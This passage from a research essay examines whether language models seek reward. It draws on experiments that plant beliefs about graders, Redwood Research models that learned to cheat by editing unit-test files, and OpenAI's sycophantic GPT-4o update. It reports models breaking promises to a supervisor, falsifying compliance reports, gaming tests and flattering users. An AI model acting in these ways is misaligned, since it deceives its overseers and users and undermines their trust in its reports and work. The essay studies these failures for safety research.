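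They also tested a higher-stakes choice, in which the model can finish a coding task only with a certain tool and can get that tool only by promising a supervisor never to use it. One copy of the model learned from its documents that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
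|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. Learning that the grader rewards honesty is what changed its behavior. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level, probably because both made honesty more prominent. The checkpoints differed in the same way in a second evaluation, which pressured the model to falsify a compliance report.

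Later checkpoints might make better use of the documents. All the checkpoints recalled the grader's preferences almost perfectly when asked directly, but later ones mentioned the documents more often in their reasoning. Højmark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only responses that recalled the preferences correctly. The rise was still very likely real, but on each of the ten evaluations they had added to their original four, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses. The pattern also held when they compared responses of similar length and when they used percentages instead of log-odds.

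### Models with known motives

A measurement like this needs checking on models whose motives are known. Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, each to please a different party: the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, each version sided most with the party it was trained to please. The version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points against users.

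On the other three evaluations, however, the version that pleased users slightly favored the grader over users. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already leaned toward the grader and the gap did move toward users. That is plausible, but a measurement biased toward the grader would produce the same pattern. Comparing two versions of a model gives safer evidence than the size of a single gap, because both versions read the same documents.

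Redwood Research trained two models that allow such a comparison, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Both were trained on coding tasks scored by unit tests, and both learned to cheat by editing the test files. On short Python problems, the average grader gap for comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood had separately judged that gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat more strongly.

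This result counts against one version of the patchwork explanation. If training had taught gpt-oss-120b only a collection of tricks for editing tests, its preference for comprehensions or loops shouldn't have depended on what a document says about graders. The documents never mentioned the tricks. Cheating on tests seems to have come with a broader readiness to meet the grader's criteria, at least on coding tasks.

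### What the grader gap measures

A simple model of the choice helps to interpret these numbers. Suppose the grader's preference for a style raises the log-odds of using it by G, the other party's preference raises them by D, and a preference against the style lowers them by the same amount. With a baseline of b, the log-odds are b + G − D in one copy and b − G + D in the other, so the gap is

2(G − D)

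The gap is therefore a difference between two influences. A model with G = 3 and D = 2 has the same gap as one with G = 1 and D = 0, even though the other party's interests affect the first model's behavior considerably and the second's not at all.

The rise in o3's gap more likely means that the grader's influence grew than that everyone else's shrank by a similar amount. The grader's gap also rose against a fictional EU regulation about coding style, which presumably had little influence to lose.

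A large gap is strong evidence that beliefs about the grader affect what the model does. An assistant that valued a fixed blend of tests and readability would have no reason to change its quotation marks when the grader's taste changed, and neither would one that followed a textbook proxy. But the model could still have a patchwork of drives, including one to please the grader that is active only on tasks that look like training. Højmark and colleagues accept this and treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input. To distinguish such a patchwork from general reward-seeking, an experimenter would have to measure the gap in settings increasingly unlike training. A general reward-seeker should still favor the grader there as long as it remembers the documents.

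The gap also doesn't show why the model wants the grader's approval. A model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to avoid modification would both follow the grader. Redwood Research discusses "honest tests" to distinguish such motives. Developers truthfully offer the model full control of its own reward in an isolated environment, even though it might not be deployed if it uses that control. A model that wants reward now should take the offer, and one that wants to be deployed should refuse. However, the model has to believe the offer, and developers who trained against bad results might only teach it not to believe such offers.

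A small gap is much harder to interpret. It fits an assistant that values the blend, follows a proxy, or has a patchwork that doesn't include the grader, but it can also mean that the assistant didn't recall the new beliefs. In the evaluation with the broken promise, Kimi K2.5 almost never wrote code to catch errors, whichever party preferred it, and it mentioned what the documents said about this in only about 1% of its responses.

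The experiment also left out the uncertainty that makes a reward-seeker look like a blend. Højmark and colleagues varied what one grader rewards, but not the odds of facing each of several graders. To test this, one copy of the model could learn that the tests grade 90% of coding answers, and another that a reader grades 90% of them. A reward-seeker should then give A in the first case and B in the second. A third copy that learned the odds were even should go back to C.

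The results have several other limits. The rise comes from a single training run, mostly on short tasks, and nearly every rate comes from one trained copy. When the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates were between 82% and 86%, but any two of those runs shared more than 80% of their documents. Training on the documents could also have changed the models in unintended ways. More capable models might detect the planted beliefs, and the method would then stop working.

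### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025, and began restoring the earlier version on April 28 because the update flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a longer account, describes the training in terms close to a blended reward. Several signals score each response, and both the choice of signals and their weights shape the final behavior.

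The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI says that each change looked beneficial by itself but that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Two changes that are harmless on their own can do damage together when reward signals are blended. In an invented example, the primary signal favors a candid answer over a flattering one by 1 point, and other signals favor the flattering answer by 0.6.

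| Version | Pull toward candor | Pull toward flattery | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 1.0 | 0.6 | Candid |
| Ratings added | 1.0 | 0.9 | Candid |
| Primary signal weakened | 0.7 | 0.6 | Candid |
| Both changes | 0.7 | 0.9 | Flattering |

A team that tested each change separately would see no problem. The real case may have worked like this, but OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't give the weights for each signal. Even the written weights might not be enough to tell, since normalization can change how much each signal counts in training.

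The account supports the explanation that training changed the behavior through a blended reward, but it is much weaker evidence about the model's motivations, because several would fit the same change. A reward-seeker would have become more agreeable once it learned that users' ratings counted. A model with a patchwork of drives could have gained a stronger drive to reassure people who seemed upset, and a model with a single proxy could have learned to make the user feel good right away.

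Two details are consistent with more than one kind of model. OpenAI reduced much of the harm without retraining the model, by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions it gets before a conversation. That shows the flattery depended on instructions, but any of the four kinds of model could have learned to follow instructions. OpenAI also found that memory of past conversations made the sycophancy worse in some cases. The memory could be a trigger in a patchwork or a clue about what a particular user tends to reward.

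The tests before release couldn't expose the conflict between signals. OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy at that stage, and its trial with a small group of users relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up rating that the update had added to the reward. The users liked the model, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had reported that its behavior felt slightly off.

A better test could have separated the explanations by leading the model to believe that a strict expert would score a conversation. A reward-seeker should then have stopped flattering, while a model that valued users' approval for its own sake should have continued. Retraining without the ratings signal would have shown only whether that signal caused the change.

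### When a blend is the better explanation

Some set of weights fits any behavior that wastes no reward, so a good fit to past choices is weak evidence unless the weights also predict new ones. An observer could fit the weights and the rival explanations to one group of requests, then write down what each predicts for another group before looking at the results. This matters most for a patchwork, which can fit any behavior if the observer may add a new trigger after each surprise.

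Only requests on which the explanations disagree provide evidence. Suppose a blend and a proxy predict different answers to each of ten requests, and the correct explanation predicts the assistant's choice 80% of the time. Each choice that matches the blend multiplies the odds in its favor by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each one that matches the proxy divides them by 4. If eight choices match the blend and two match the proxy, the odds shift toward the blend by a factor of 4⁶, or about 4,000. Similar requests don't give independent evidence, so the ten should come from different kinds of task.

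The weights must also stay the same when beliefs about the grader change. The observer needs to confirm that the assistant recalls the new beliefs while it works and that they shift the odds enough to change the best answer. If the assistant still gives C, reward-seeking becomes unlikely. If it switches to A when it believes the tests are grading and to B when it believes the reader is, a blended reward still predicts its behavior correctly, but the weights reflect its estimates of who is grading rather than what it values.

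An assistant that values the blend should also ignore a test folder that doesn't affect the quality of the answer, and it should choose an odd-looking answer that both graders would prefer. No published experiment has run all of these tests on one model. The evidence already suggests that the late o3 checkpoint did not follow a fixed blend, at least on the tasks where its honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. For GPT-4o, the public evidence supports a blend only as a description of the training.
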